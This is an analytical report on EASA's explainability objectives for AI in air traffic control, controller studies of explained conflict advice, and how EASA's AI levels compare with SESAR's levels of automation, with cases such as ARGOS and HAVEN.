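EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. An explanation is one piece of that information, such as a line on a display giving the reason for a proposed turn.

The right amount of detail depends on the reader. Engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators need a detailed view of how the model works, and EASA groups their needs under development explainability. Operational explainability is for end users, who in a control centre are the controllers and the room supervisor. They need enough detail to understand what the system has done, anticipate what it will do next and judge how far to trust it.

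In its 2026 conference paper, EASA describes explanation more broadly, as covering a system's intended function, limitations and assumptions as well as its outputs. A note that nobody has tested a tool in very strong winds would fit this description, although it explains no particular output.

### The objectives for operational explanations

Ten objectives in Issue 2, EXP-10 to EXP-19, concern explanations for the end user. Under EXP-10, the applicant identifies what needs explaining for each output that matters to the controller's tasks. For example, a proposed turn usually needs a reason, but the aircraft's call sign beside it doesn't.

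EXP-11 requires explanations to be clear and unambiguous. EASA expects the controller to perceive them correctly, understand them in the context of the task and be able to act on them. EXP-12 requires them to be relevant, which means that the controller can use them to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. That rules out a list of the network's strongest internal connections, however accurate, because no controller could tell from it whether a turn is safe. EASA suggests six kinds of information that an explanation might contain:

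| Kind of information | Example for a proposed right turn |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the two aircraft at least 5 miles apart |
| Training background | The model learned from this sector's traffic, without military exercises |
| Usual reasoning | The model normally turns the aircraft that will reach the crossing second |
| Context | The calculation included the northbound aircraft and a storm |
| Trade-off | A smaller turn saves fuel but leaves less margin |
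| Data sources | Radar positions and the filed flight plan, without radio calls |

These six are examples, not requirements, and nobody could read them all for every turn. The most helpful one depends on the case. For example, if a pilot has just agreed by radio to fly around a storm, a controller who can see that the system uses the filed route will immediately understand why its proposal makes no sense.

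EXP-13 requires the applicant to decide how detailed the explanations should be, given the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. A newcomer may need the full reasoning and an experienced controller only one line. Neither can take in a long explanation in an urgent situation. Where a system has adjustable explanations, EXP-14 lets users set the level of detail. Developers can also fix a default or make the system adapt to the situation within set limits.

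Trust is an awkward basis for deciding how much to explain. EASA reasons that people who trust a system may accept less detail, while people who distrust it may ask for more. This probably describes what users want, but a controller who trusts the system too readily is the most likely to miss an error and would get the least help in finding it. Applicants would do better to set a minimum explanation that is always given, whatever the controller prefers, such as the distance a proposed turn will leave between the aircraft.

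Under EXP-15 and EXP-16, the applicant defines when an explanation becomes available, and the controller should be able to ask for one, or for more detail. Part of the explaining happens in training, before work begins. Controllers who have learned which aircraft a tool normally turns can work out the reason for most of its proposals themselves, which EASA calls latent explainability.

During operations, EASA wants users to be informed before any action that affects how the operation proceeds, so that the action does not startle them. EASA gives the example of a system that can lower an aircraft's landing gear. The crew should know before it does so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. The case for explaining in advance is stronger for more short-term, tactical matters. Long-term strategy can be explained while the action is under way. An explanation can also come afterwards,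 for instance when the situation was too urgent for an earlier one to help.

EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid. It is probably the hardest objective to meet. EASA suggests means of compliance for most of the other objectives, but none for this one.

The last two objectives concern the system's limits. Developers define the conditions under which a model performs as specified, and the system should monitor whether its inputs stay within them. If unusual winds take the model outside those conditions and make it unsafe to use, EXP-19 requires that the controller be warned in time to take corrective action. EXP-18 requires the controller's training and instructions to include a procedure for such warnings. At 1B, the procedure might be to ignore the proposed headings until the wind drops. At 2B, it must also specify who takes over the aircraft the system is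 handling.

### How the requirement grows with authority

Chapter D of Issue 2 marks the AI levels at which each objective applies, and those marks are decisive for an applicant. EASA's general guidance on the levels leads to this pattern:

| Objectives | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 to EXP-13: need, clarity, relevance, detail | Existing interface guidance instead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
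| EXP-14: adjustable detail | Existing interface guidance instead | If available | If available | If available |
| EXP-15 and EXP-16: timing and requests | Existing interface guidance instead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EXP-17: validity | Existing interface guidance instead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EXP-18 and EXP-19: warnings about limits | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |

EASA expects monitoring of a model's inputs, which is part of development explainability, to be necessary at all AI levels. Controllers at level 1A will therefore probably need to be told the results, since the monitoring would achieve little otherwise.

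EASA asks for more explanation at higher levels because users who hand over authority become less aware of the logic behind decisions. A controller with a 1A display still does the reasoning, but one with a 1B tool needs grounds for accepting or rejecting its conclusion. At 2B, the controller may have to negotiate with the system and cannot do so without knowing what its proposal is based on.

As authority moves from the controller to the AI system, the controller needs explanations more but has less time to read them. EASA acknowledges this conflict for both Level 2 classes and expects designers to weigh operational needs and the level of detail against the mental effort of understanding an explanation.

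Issue 2 only outlines Level 3. A 3A user will need enough explanation to override the system, while 3B has no end user. The post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 3 keeps the division into operational and development explainability, but it describes no explanation objectives specific to Level 3. A 3A alert would still have to explain more than a 2B message, because the controller has not been following the traffic. The alert would need to include what the system has already tried, which aircraft it is still handling and how much time is left.

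### One turn explained at 1B and at 2B

For the two converging airliners, eight minutes before they are closest, a 1B tool might display this proposal:

> The system recommends turning the eastbound aircraft right 5° so that it passes 7 NM behind the northbound aircraft instead of 3 NM. This creates no other conflict for 15 minutes. Turning right 10° would increase the distance to 11 NM but make the route longer. This advice is valid for 3 minutes.

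A five-degree turn is enough if the aircraft makes it within 3 minutes 53 seconds. If the instruction and the pilot's readback take 15 seconds, and the pilot and aircraft need another 15 to respond, the controller has about 3 minutes 20 seconds to decide. In practice, the controller has less time because of other traffic. A controller who can spare 25 seconds might use 5 to find the two aircraft, 10 to read the 30 words at three words a second, and 10 to compare the turn with the surrounding traffic.

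At 2B, the system has already sent the turn to the pilot by data link, and the controller needs to know whether to stop it:

> Sent: eastbound right 5°, 7 NM behind northbound. Awaiting pilot.

If the aircraft starts to turn 30 seconds after the system sends the message, a controller who wants to cancel the turn before it starts has **4 seconds to read the message, compared with 10 at 1B**. The other 26 seconds are needed for the radio call and readback (15), finding the aircraft (5) and judging the turn (6). The message's ten words take a little over 3 seconds to read. The longer 1B text would take 10, so the controller would finish cancelling 6 seconds after the turn had begun. A later correction would still work, because the conflict is minutes away, but the pilot would have to reverse a turn that had just started.

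EASA's guidance on timing suggests that the system should explain a heading change before the action, because the change is short-term and tactical. If the system displayed the turn ten seconds before sending it, the controller would have 14 seconds to read instead of 4. The delay would reduce the final distance between the aircraft by less than a tenth of a mile.

The short message leaves out information that the controller should be able to call up under EXP-16, such as the alternatives and the data sources. At 2B, the display should also show when the system will return the aircraft to its course and that this task is still assigned to the system. EASA also expects explanations to include the system's confidence in its output where needed. A percentage would be hard to use in 4 seconds. "At least 6 NM" would be easier because the controller can compare it directly with the required 5 NM.

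### What engineers and investigators need

Objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 cover development explainability. The applicant lists the people other than end users who need explanations and determines what each group needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help engineers find remaining bias and show that the model has no unintended behaviour. Some methods explain the whole model, while others explain a single output. For single outputs, EASA mentions saliency maps, which mark the inputs that most affected the result. EASA offers these methods only as illustrations for now, because they apply mainly to networks that analyse images.

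Under EXP-09, the applicant must provide the means to record and retrieve operational data. The service provider uses the records to monitor whether people operate the system safely. The applicant uses them to check whether the system still performs as expected, for example whether traffic has drifted away from the training data. Investigators use them to reconstruct accidents and serious incidents. Recording must start automatically, no later than when the system starts, and continue while the system operates.

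If two aircraft lost separation after a 2B system had turned one of them, an investigator would need the inputs and outputs in the order they occurred, the controller's actions and any unexpected behaviour. The inputs could be more useful than the explanation on the screen at the time, because engineers can feed them to the model again and reproduce the turn, as long as the provider has kept the exact version of the frozen model. They can then change one input at a time, such as removing the storm, correcting a late radar position or adding the pilot's radio call. If the model no longer produces the turn once they correct the radar position, the late position was one of the causes.

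The investigator would still need a record of what was on the screen and when, because the controller acted on the display. A ground system needs storage that keeps data for long periods without power, and tools to convert the data into a form people can analyse. It does not need the crash-resistant memory that EASA asks for on board aircraft.

### MAHALO: familiar advice or explained advice

Two SESAR-funded projects, MAHALO and ARTIMATION, tested explanations of conflict solutions with controllers. MAHALO compared two ways of making advice acceptable: explaining it, or making it resemble what the controller would have done. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* names the combinations, calling an AI "confusing" if it does "the right thing" without visible reasons and "peculiar" if it does a strange thing for visible reasons. Both labels depend on treating the controller's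 own solution as the right one, which is convenient for an experiment, but the controller's solution is not always right.

Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, ran the experiment with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the data of 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts without advice. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a heading change for each conflict. The advice followed either the controller's own style, the style of the group, or an optimised solution that ignored controllers' preferences. It came with one of three amounts of information:

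- a line showing the proposed heading
- the line and a diagram of the speeds and headings that would lead to a conflict
- the line, the diagram and a text on the chosen solution, including the separation it aimed for

Each controller worked through all nine combinations in two traffic situations, for a total of 18 runs. Westin and colleagues recorded whether the controllers accepted or changed the advice, how long they took, and how much the separation they achieved differed from the advised separation. The controllers rated their agreement with the advice, their understanding of it, their workload, and how similar the advice was to their own solution.

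How closely the advice matched a controller's own style affected whether they accepted it, how far they agreed with it and how they resolved the conflicts. With the optimised advice, the separation distance mattered most, and controllers responded better when it was close to the margin they preferred. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that the amount of explanation had no consistent effect across the three kinds of advice, but that its effect depended on how closely the advice matched the controller's style.

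The team built the personal advice from consistent patterns in each controller's solutions, because there was too little data to train a model on each controller. The controllers saw each of the two conflicts nine times, so they may have needed little explanation by the later runs. More importantly, the advice varied in style but not in whether it was safe. The experiment could therefore show whether explanations made sound advice more acceptable, but not whether they helped controllers reject unsound advice.

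### ARTIMATION: three displays of the same kind of solution

ARTIMATION used a genetic algorithm, which generates many possible sets of flight paths and repeatedly improves the best ones. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues showed the algorithm's solutions to 21 participants, about half experienced controllers and half students near the end of their training. The "black box" display showed only the solution, with the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. A heat map added green areas for safe paths and red areas for conflicts. A storyboard presented the solution step by step, along with an alternative and the last moment at which the solution would still work.

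For each conflict, the participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and then studied one display for up to a minute, with the option of moving on after 30 seconds. They drew the solution they would use and rated several statements from 1 to 5. The team also took measurements of brain activity and skin response. The average ratings included these:

| Statement | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
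| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the tool proposed it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the tool proposed it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| The tool is clear and understandable | 3.67 | 3.22 | 2.56 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
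| The tool improved my situation awareness of the conflict | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |

The added explanations made the solution harder to understand and did not improve participants' understanding of the reasons for it. In hard conflicts, where an explanation should help most, all three displays scored the same on understanding of the reasons. Ratings for confidence and situation awareness were slightly higher with explanations, which is not reassuring because participants did not report understanding the solution or its reasons any better.

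These differences are small. Allowing for rounding, each average is a whole number of ninths, which 21 answers would not normally produce, so the averages probably come from 9 or 18 answers. Even so, they don't suggest that a little more reading time would have helped, because the participants already had far longer than a busy controller would. Hurter and colleagues conclude that explanations are not always necessary.

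### A 2026 trial in a simulated UK sector

In Project Bluebird, the British service provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are developing agents that could propose clearances to controllers. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to comment aloud as they watched two agents work in a simulated sector. One, Hawk, follows rules and decides one clearance at a time. The other, Falcon, optimises the plans of several aircraft together. Both displays circled the aircraft relevant to a decision, and Falcon's also showed its complete plans.

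The circles helped the controllers find faults. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because another, only 12 knots faster, was catching up with it. At that rate, a gap of 10 miles takes 25 minutes to shrink to 5. The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious. They welcomed Falcon's complete plans but found there was a lot to interpret in them.

Seeing an agent's reasons did not guarantee that controllers trusted it. They became more negative when an agent repeatedly failed to plan early, and Procter and colleagues note that even a safe and transparent agent may lose trust if it falls short of professional standards. Their findings are preliminary, and they do not report the number of participants. The controllers were also watching rather than controlling traffic, so they could give more attention to the explanations.

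### Whether more explanation gives better decisions

None of the three studies supports the assumption that controllers decide better with more explanation. They don't refute it either, because MAHALO and ARTIMATION mainly measured how controllers received the advice. Acceptance can rise while decisions get worse. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. Without explanations, controllers accept 90% of the good proposals and 40% of the wrong ones. With persuasive explanations, they accept 95% and 60%. Overall acceptance rises from 89% to 94%, but controllers also accept 12 wrong proposals instead of 8.

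A useful explanation should make controllers more likely to accept good advice and less likely to accept bad advice. The Bluebird trial comes closer to showing this benefit. Its display let controllers recognise poor judgement, and their trust fell for good reason. EASA also accepts that an explanation may lower trust, for instance when it warns of a malfunction. An experiment can measure whether explanations help controllers judge advice only if it includes both good and bad advice.

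Cocchioni and colleagues draw practical guidelines from MAHALO and ARTIMATION. They recommend more explanation where the system's approach differs from the controller's, and for work without time pressure, such as planning. In urgent situations, they consider it enough to state the separation that the advice aims for. They also suggest that personalised advice may reduce the need for explanations. However, advice that copies a controller's habits will also copy the bad ones, and the system's agreement with the controller will then make an error look correct. Cocchioni and colleagues also warn that imitating individual controllers may worsen overall performance.

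### Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful

An explanation is faithful only if it gives the factors that determined the output, but a controller may find an unfaithful one convincing. Suppose a network proposes turning the eastbound airliner right, and the display gives the northbound aircraft as the reason. The turn is sensible and the reason is plausible. But the network may have learned that this airline's flights usually turn right at that point, and would propose the same turn with no other traffic nearby. The controller would not notice that the explanation was false until this pattern led to a bad proposal.

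A simple experiment shows how hard this can be to judge. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a network to steer one aircraft across a grid of 40 by 40 miles and around a circular no-fly zone. At each step, the network estimates a value Q(s, a), the future reward it expects from action a in situation s. It can turn the aircraft five degrees left, turn it five degrees right or keep the heading, and it picks the action with the highest value. The saliency map is the gradient

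∂Q_max/∂s,

which measures how much the highest value would change if each input changed slightly. Near the no-fly zone, the zone's coordinates dominate the map. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as the agent giving priority to safety.

The map does not establish that. As they describe the task, the zone was always in the middle of the grid, so its coordinates never changed during training. The network could not learn what different coordinates would mean. It may simply have learned to avoid the middle.

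The gradient is also the wrong measure for explaining a choice. If a small change in an input raises the values of all three actions equally, that input has high saliency but no influence on which action is chosen. Explaining why the aircraft turned left and not right would require examining how each input changes the difference Q(s, left) − Q(s, right). Mehmeti and colleagues call the map a preliminary approach, and they did not test its faithfulness or its use by controllers.

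One way around the problem is to explain the traffic instead of the model. According to Cocchioni and colleagues, MAHALO's diagram did this by showing the constraints of the conflict. The controller can see that a turn leads clear of the other aircraft without knowing why the network proposed it. For separation advice at 1B, this may well be the better explanation, because the controller mainly needs to know whether the turn is safe. It passes EASA's test of relevance, although it fits less well with a definition that refers to how the system produces its results. At 2B it is not enough, because the controller must also anticipate the system's next action. It also would not help an investigator find out why a network selected a dangerous turn.

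Another way is to take the explanation directly from the calculation. Falcon's display shows the plans its optimiser produced and the aircraft it considered together, so the explanation is unlikely to be false. A deep neural network contains no list of reasons to display, so its developers have to infer them.

For such networks, applicants need a test of validity under EXP-17. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a digital twin (a detailed simulation) of UK en-route airspace, applies several of EASA's objectives to AI agents. It treats the validity of explanations as a natural result of having people assess the agents' planning. These assessments can expose explanations that make no sense to a controller but are unlikely to expose false ones that sound plausible, because the assessor sees only the plan and the explanation, not what produced them.

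Engineers could test whether explanations are faithful by rerunning the frozen model on recorded conflicts between just two aircraft. They would remove the aircraft that the explanation gives as the reason for a turn. If the model still proposes the turn, that aircraft was not the reason. They would also change something the explanation leaves out, such as the airline. If the proposal changes, the explanation was incomplete. An applicant could repeat this on thousands of conflicts and report how often the explanations fail, and EASA could set a limit for each level.

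## How the levels match SESAR's levels of automation

SESAR's levels of automation rank air traffic systems by how much of a task the automation performs, whether or not it uses AI. The current scale appears in the 2025 edition of the European ATM Master Plan, SESAR 3 Joint Undertaking's plan for developing European air traffic management until 2045. The plan pairs each level with one of EASA's AI levels. The pairs give a good first estimate of how much authority a controller keeps, but an applicant cannot use them to classify a system. Some highly automated systems have no AI level, and a system's level of automation can change several times in a shift while its AI level stays the same.

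### The scale in the 2025 Master Plan

The scale divides each task into perception, analysis, decision and execution, which correspond to the four functions that EASA took from Parasuraman and colleagues. It has five levels, and the plan names the controller's role at all of them except level 0:

| SESAR level | What the automation does | Controller's role | Controller's authority | EASA AI level, if the automation uses AI |
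|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, low automation | Gathers, exchanges and analyses data | Not named; takes all decisions and carries them out | Full | 1A |
| 1, decision support | Offers several options or the whole "solution space" | Enhanced decision-maker | Full | 1B |
| 2, resolution support | Proposes the best solution and carries out what the controller approves | Director | Full | 2A |
| 3, conditional automation | Selects the best solution and carries it out | Supervisor, who can override or improve decisions | Partial | 2B |
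| 4, confined automation | Takes all decisions and actions within a predefined scope | Safeguarder, who supervises on request | Limited | 3A |

The solution space is the full set of instructions that would solve a problem, such as every heading that keeps two aircraft far enough apart. At levels 0 and 1, the controller may have help carrying out an instruction, such as a data link that sends it.

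SESAR 3 Joint Undertaking's *Why this update and what are the key changes?* presents the plan as aligning SESAR's automation strategy with EASA's Roadmap 2.0, but the wording is closer to Issue 2 of the Concept Paper. Automation acts under "direction" at SESAR's level 2, "supervision" at level 3 and "safeguarding" at level 4, the kinds of oversight that define EASA's levels 2A, 2B and 3A respectively.

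SESAR's published scale stops at confined automation and has no level 5, so EASA's level 3B has no SESAR counterpart. *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* (Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues) reports that SESAR's preparatory material for the plan proposed six levels, the highest being full autonomy without human supervision.

The two scales' level numbers are easy to confuse. SESAR's level 3 corresponds to EASA's 2B, where the controller can intervene in every action, whereas EASA's Level 3 begins where the controller can no longer do so. A supplier who advertises "level 3 automation" without naming the scale could mean either. Level 0 is even more confusing, because SESAR uses it for tools that inform the controller, while EASA's draft Level 0 is for systems that have no contact with the end user.

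Older SESAR documents also need careful reading, because their "level 4" may not match the present definition. A 2022 call for research proposals, reproduced in the EU's research database CORDIS as *Industrial Research & Validation for Connected and Automated ATM*, asked for "level 4" functions in en-route and approach control three years before that definition appeared.

### The director: 1B or 2A

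According to the plan's description of roles, the director evaluates the automation's best solution, improves it where necessary and has the final say. A tool that only proposed solutions would count as decision support, which is 1B under EASA's rules. But the plan's definition of level 2 adds that the automation then carries out the solution "when due and if safe", which justifies the official match with 2A.

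It also requires the automation to do more than pass on a message. Suppose the controller approves a five-degree right turn for the eastbound airliner in the crossing conflict, to take effect when the aircraft enters the sector two minutes later. Meanwhile, another aircraft starts to climb into the airliner's new path. The automation checks the turn again, finds it unsafe and holds it back. It has now decided against a turn that the controller approved. It has to tell the controller immediately, because a five-degree turn will soon no longer be enough.

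If a trained model makes this last check or chooses the moment to send the turn, the system is level 2A. If the model only proposes the turn and a conventional program does the rest, an applicant could argue for level 1B, but 2A is the safer assumption.

Small changes in the design can move a tool on one scale and not on the other. In the following examples, a trained model does all the work that the controller does not:

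| Design | SESAR level | EASA AI level |
|---|---|---|
| The tool shows several turns; the controller picks one and instructs the pilot by radio | 1 | 1B |
| The tool proposes only the best turn; the controller decides and instructs the pilot by radio | Between 1 and 2 | 1B |
| The tool proposes the best turn; the controller approves it and the system sends it | 2 | 2A |
| The system announces a turn and sends it unless the controller objects in time | 3 | 2A if the controller can check every decision, otherwise 2B |
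| The system chooses and sends turns while the controller supervises | 3 | 2B |

The second design does not fit SESAR's scale because level 1 offers a choice and level 2 includes execution. The fourth design does not follow the official match between EASA's and SESAR's levels. It goes beyond SESAR's level 2 because no controller has to approve the turn, but EASA's level 2A requires only an opportunity to check and veto it.

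Lanzi and colleagues had similar problems when they applied both scales to four new concepts for managing airspace and capacity. They found the level of automation ambiguous for decision support, detection and prediction functions. Their work was part of HUCAN, a SESAR project on certification.

### The supervisor and the safeguarder

At SESAR's level 3, the supervisor decides which aircraft or tasks to leave to the automation. This fits well with the adjustable task allocation in EASA's level 2B.

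The levels match less closely on situation awareness. SESAR 3 Joint Undertaking expects the supervisor to override a decision because of an "operational understanding that is not known to automation". But at EASA's level 2B, the system should be able to take in such information. A system could meet SESAR's definition of level 3 by letting the controller cancel its turns, and still fall short of EASA's teaming objectives because it doesn't take in the controller's reasons for cancelling them.

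The plan also weakens the supervisor's advantage. Controllers would work across wider areas, and their competence would be tied to operating the system rather than to specific sectors. A controller who knows the system well but the sector only slightly has less local knowledge, and so less basis for overriding the automation at the right moment.

SESAR's level 4 differs from EASA's level 3A in when the controller may intervene. In SESAR's definition, "any human intervention" returns the system to level 3. The definition does not limit intervention to safety reasons, so a controller could apparently intervene just to save fuel, which EASA's level 3A does not allow.

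The official match of SESAR's level 4 with EASA's 3A is sensible, even though SESAR's safeguarder has more formal freedom than EASA's. The controller may intervene at any time, which might suggest 2B, but the automation acts "silently" at level 4, and a controller who receives no message about a turn has little chance of stopping it.

### Automation without AI

The SESAR 3 Joint Undertaking expects simple tasks and situations to allow high levels of automation without AI, and more complex tasks to need it. For example, a program could resolve the crossing conflict using only fixed rules. It would test right turns for the aircraft due to reach the crossing second, in steps of one degree, calculate the resulting distance between the aircraft each time, and send the first turn that left enough room.

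This program would be at SESAR's level 3 if a controller supervised it, and at level 4 if it worked silently within a defined scope. Under Issue 2, EASA would give it no AI level in either case, because it contains no machine learning.

That may change, because Proposed Issue 3 also covers symbolic AI. A program that only calculates distances probably would not count as symbolic AI, but one that applied several hundred rules collected from experienced controllers might. The distinction will matter if symbolic, rule-based AI supports complex decisions by 2045, as SESAR 3 Joint Undertaking forecasts in the Master Plan.

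It makes little difference to the controller whether a rule or a neural network produced an instruction to turn. Supervising a dozen automatic instructions takes the same attention either way, and the skills needed to correct them fade just as quickly. A provider introducing a rule-based system at level 3 would do well to apply EASA's teaming objectives anyway, especially those on showing who is responsible for each task.

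### ARGOS at Maastricht

The closest real case is ARGOS, a project of EUROCONTROL's Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and part of Germany. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a future system that shows the controller all conflict-free solutions, proposes the best ones and may carry them out on its own under certain conditions, such as night traffic. The project therefore covers SESAR's levels 1 and 2 and, for some traffic, level 3 or 4.

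In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Peter Hendrickx, the centre's head of ATM development, gives two aims for air traffic control. The system should keep aircraft separated fully automatically in basic situations, and support the controller with automated decision-making and execution in complex ones. Hendrickx does not use the Master Plan's levels, but the first aim fits level 4 if nobody needs to monitor the system and level 3 if a controller supervises it. The second is closest to level 2, provided that the controller approves each solution. ARGOS would therefore have to sort traffic into basic and complex, which is one of its listed requirements.

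Another requirement is that solutions must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart at the present moment, 6 at one minute ahead and 8 at eight minutes ahead, presumably because predictions become less certain with time. In the crossing conflict, a five-degree turn leaves about 7 miles, which meets the legal minimum but not this requirement. A seven-degree turn leaves about 8.5 miles, which meets both. ARGOS should also send aircraft directly to their exit point where it can, let them climb early and descend late, and keep its solutions stable.

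At level 4, there may be no controller listening when a pilot confirms an instruction, so the system needs another way to detect mistakes. Hendrickx describes automatic checks of clearances sent by data link. After sending a new altitude, the ground system would compare it with the altitude the crew has selected, which the aircraft transmits. For a change of route, it would compare the new route with the aircraft's own predicted path.

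ARGOS is also a good test of EASA's rules because AI plays only a small part in it. According to *Keynote Presentation by J Santurbano*, the system resolves conflicts with equations of motion, and AI might supply the aircraft's speed profiles. Hendrickx similarly lists a machine-learning model for climb and descent rates and speeds, with inputs such as aircraft type, operator, airports and temperature.

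Without that model, ARGOS has no AI level under Issue 2. With it, the system is 1A, like EUROCONTROL's climb-rate predictor, if only the trained part counts. It is 3A if the conventional program that chooses and sends turns without anyone checking them also counts. SESAR's official match also gives 3A, but is based on the assumption that AI makes level 4 possible, whereas in ARGOS this is mostly due to the equations. Without a clear answer from EASA, an applicant would have to assume 3A.

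ARGOS can serve as a real example of such a design, but not yet as proof that level 4 works in live traffic, because Hendrickx shows a prototype and EUROCONTROL's factsheet describes the functions as future ones. TU Delft (2024) reports that Maastricht introduced a tool in March 2024 that helps controllers make faster and more intuitive decisions, and that the university was working with the centre on a "virtual colleague". TU Delft does not connect the tool with ARGOS, and a tool that helps controllers decide would be at SESAR's level 1.

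### A system that changes level during a shift

An invented night shift shows how a system's level of automation can change while its AI level stays fixed:

| Time | Situation | SESAR level | EASA AI level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | Evening traffic; the controller supervises the system | 3 | 3A |
| 00:30 | Traffic is light and simple; the system works alone | 4 | 3A |
| 03:10 | A thunderstorm reaches the sector; the system asks for supervision | 3 | 3A |
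| 04:00 | The storm has passed | 4 | 3A |
| 05:30 | The controller changes one clearance | 3 | 3A |

Developers can use EASA's level to work out what they have to design for, and the design must suit the most demanding mode even if the provider uses that mode for only a few hours a night. The level is much less useful to someone investigating an incident that happened at 03:15, who needs to know that the controller had been responsible for supervising the traffic for only five minutes. SESAR's level shows this.

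A system of this kind also has to give the controller the explanations and the view of the current allocation pattern that EASA expects at 2B when it is 22:00, and mainly early alerts at 00:30. If an applicant designed only for the 3A mode, the screen could show the controller too little at 22:00.

The change at 03:10 is the most hazardous. If the controller needs 10 seconds to become familiar with each of 12 aircraft, they cannot supervise effectively for the first two minutes. Each airliner flies 16 miles in that time. A storm moving at 30 knots covers one mile, so the system can easily detect it in advance, but a radar failure may come without warning.

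The Master Plan is inconsistent about when the system should request human supervision. In the definition of level 4, the system does so if it is "outside the predefined scope", but in the description of the safeguarder's role, it suggests a lower level of automation when it is "at risk" of leaving that scope. The second version is safer because, under the first, the controller's two minutes start only after the system has reached a situation it was not designed for.

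When the controller alters one clearance at 05:30, the system returns to level 3 under the definition, which does not specify whether this applies to that aircraft or to the whole sector. If the whole sector returns to level 3, correcting one aircraft would oblige the controller to supervise all the others too, which might discourage useful corrections. If only that aircraft does, the sector would have two levels at once, and the display would need to show which level applied to each aircraft.

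Developers would also have to stop the level from changing too often. If the scope ended at 12 aircraft and the number in the sector alternated between 12 and 13, the controller's role would change every time. Separate limits for leaving and returning to level 4, such as leaving at 13 aircraft and returning only at 9, would prevent this. Lanzi and colleagues consider liability risks particularly relevant to systems that move between full automation and working with a person, and call for clear protocols and timely human intervention. CODA, the adaptive assistant for en-route controllers, would have the same problem if it changed the division of work often.

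### HAVEN and its "Digital ATCO"

HAVEN, a SESAR project, plans to test these changes of level with controllers. The French manufacturer Thales coordinates the project, and the other partners include service providers from eight countries. SESAR 3 Joint Undertaking's *Grant Agreement* (April 2026) gives the target as level 4 of the Master Plan's scale, "Confined Automation".

The central component is a "Digital ATCO" (air traffic controller), which plans the traffic in a sector and assigns work to smaller modules. These modules detect and resolve conflicts, keep aircraft clear of bad weather, issue clearances, coordinate with neighbouring sectors and communicate with pilots. Earlier research produced a conventional program for resolving conflicts. HAVEN is to add a second one, based on reinforcement learning or another AI technique, which would work alongside it.

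In the planned simulations, controllers will hand over part of the traffic to the system, such as flights with no detected conflict, and may leave selected flights entirely to it. They will also switch between levels 3 and 4 to test whether full delegation is feasible and when the system should return to less automation. The scenarios use French, Swedish and Hungarian airspace. According to CORDIS, controllers will take part in real-time simulations and EASA will support the certification work.

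The selected flights suggest that HAVEN's developers think level 4 can apply to individual aircraft. The trials could therefore help settle whether one intervention should affect the whole sector.

A working Digital ATCO with a trained conflict resolver would be 3A under EASA's levels, even in a simulation run that used only level 3. The conventional resolver would not lower the level, because the system could still use the AI-based one. Issue 2 covers neither Level 3 nor reinforcement learning, so this part of HAVEN depends on Proposed Issue 3 or a later text. This makes the planned service contract with EASA more useful, because the agency can comment on the design before its guidance is complete.

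Descriptions of the controller's role in HAVEN vary. sUAS News' *SESAR* (2026) reports that the Digital ATCO would perform routine tasks while controllers remain "in the loop" and in control of critical decisions. The grant agreement describes a platform that "autonomously controls traffic". These descriptions are compatible only if every critical decision lies outside the system's scope, because at level 4 the automation takes all decisions within that scope. However, the Digital ATCO is also supposed to resolve conflicts between airliners, which involves critical decisions.

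The project is to last three years, so final results are unlikely before 2029. It aims for technology readiness level 6, at which a technology has worked in a realistic environment. The AI elements start from about readiness level 2, and the SESAR 3 Joint Undertaking accepts that some parts may not reach level 6.

### The targets for 2030, 2035 and 2045

The Master Plan sets targets for three dates. The official match gives an AI level for each, if AI performs the work in question:

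| By | Target for European air traffic management | Implied EASA AI level |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Level 0 | 1A |
| 2035 | Level 2 | 2A |
| 2045 | Level 4 in certain phases of flight, lower outside the system's scope | 3A |

The targets describe Europe as a whole, so a single centre can be ahead of them. Maastricht's 2024 decision tool is consistent with a target of level 0 for 2030, and a 1B system at one airport would be too.

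At the plan's starting point in 2025, controllers give most clearances by voice. They can send simple ones by data link to aircraft en route, but pilots cannot load these directly into their aircraft's systems. Machine learning has a marginal role, mainly in managing traffic flows and in airport processes away from the runway.

The 2030 target in SESAR 3 Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* changed between the draft and the final version. In the draft, AI would still be used only marginally by 2030, while platforms designed for level 4 would be well advanced. The final version includes a progressive introduction of AI, including in air traffic control itself, but refers to platforms designed for "level 2 and above". It therefore introduces AI earlier but commits less firmly to level 4.

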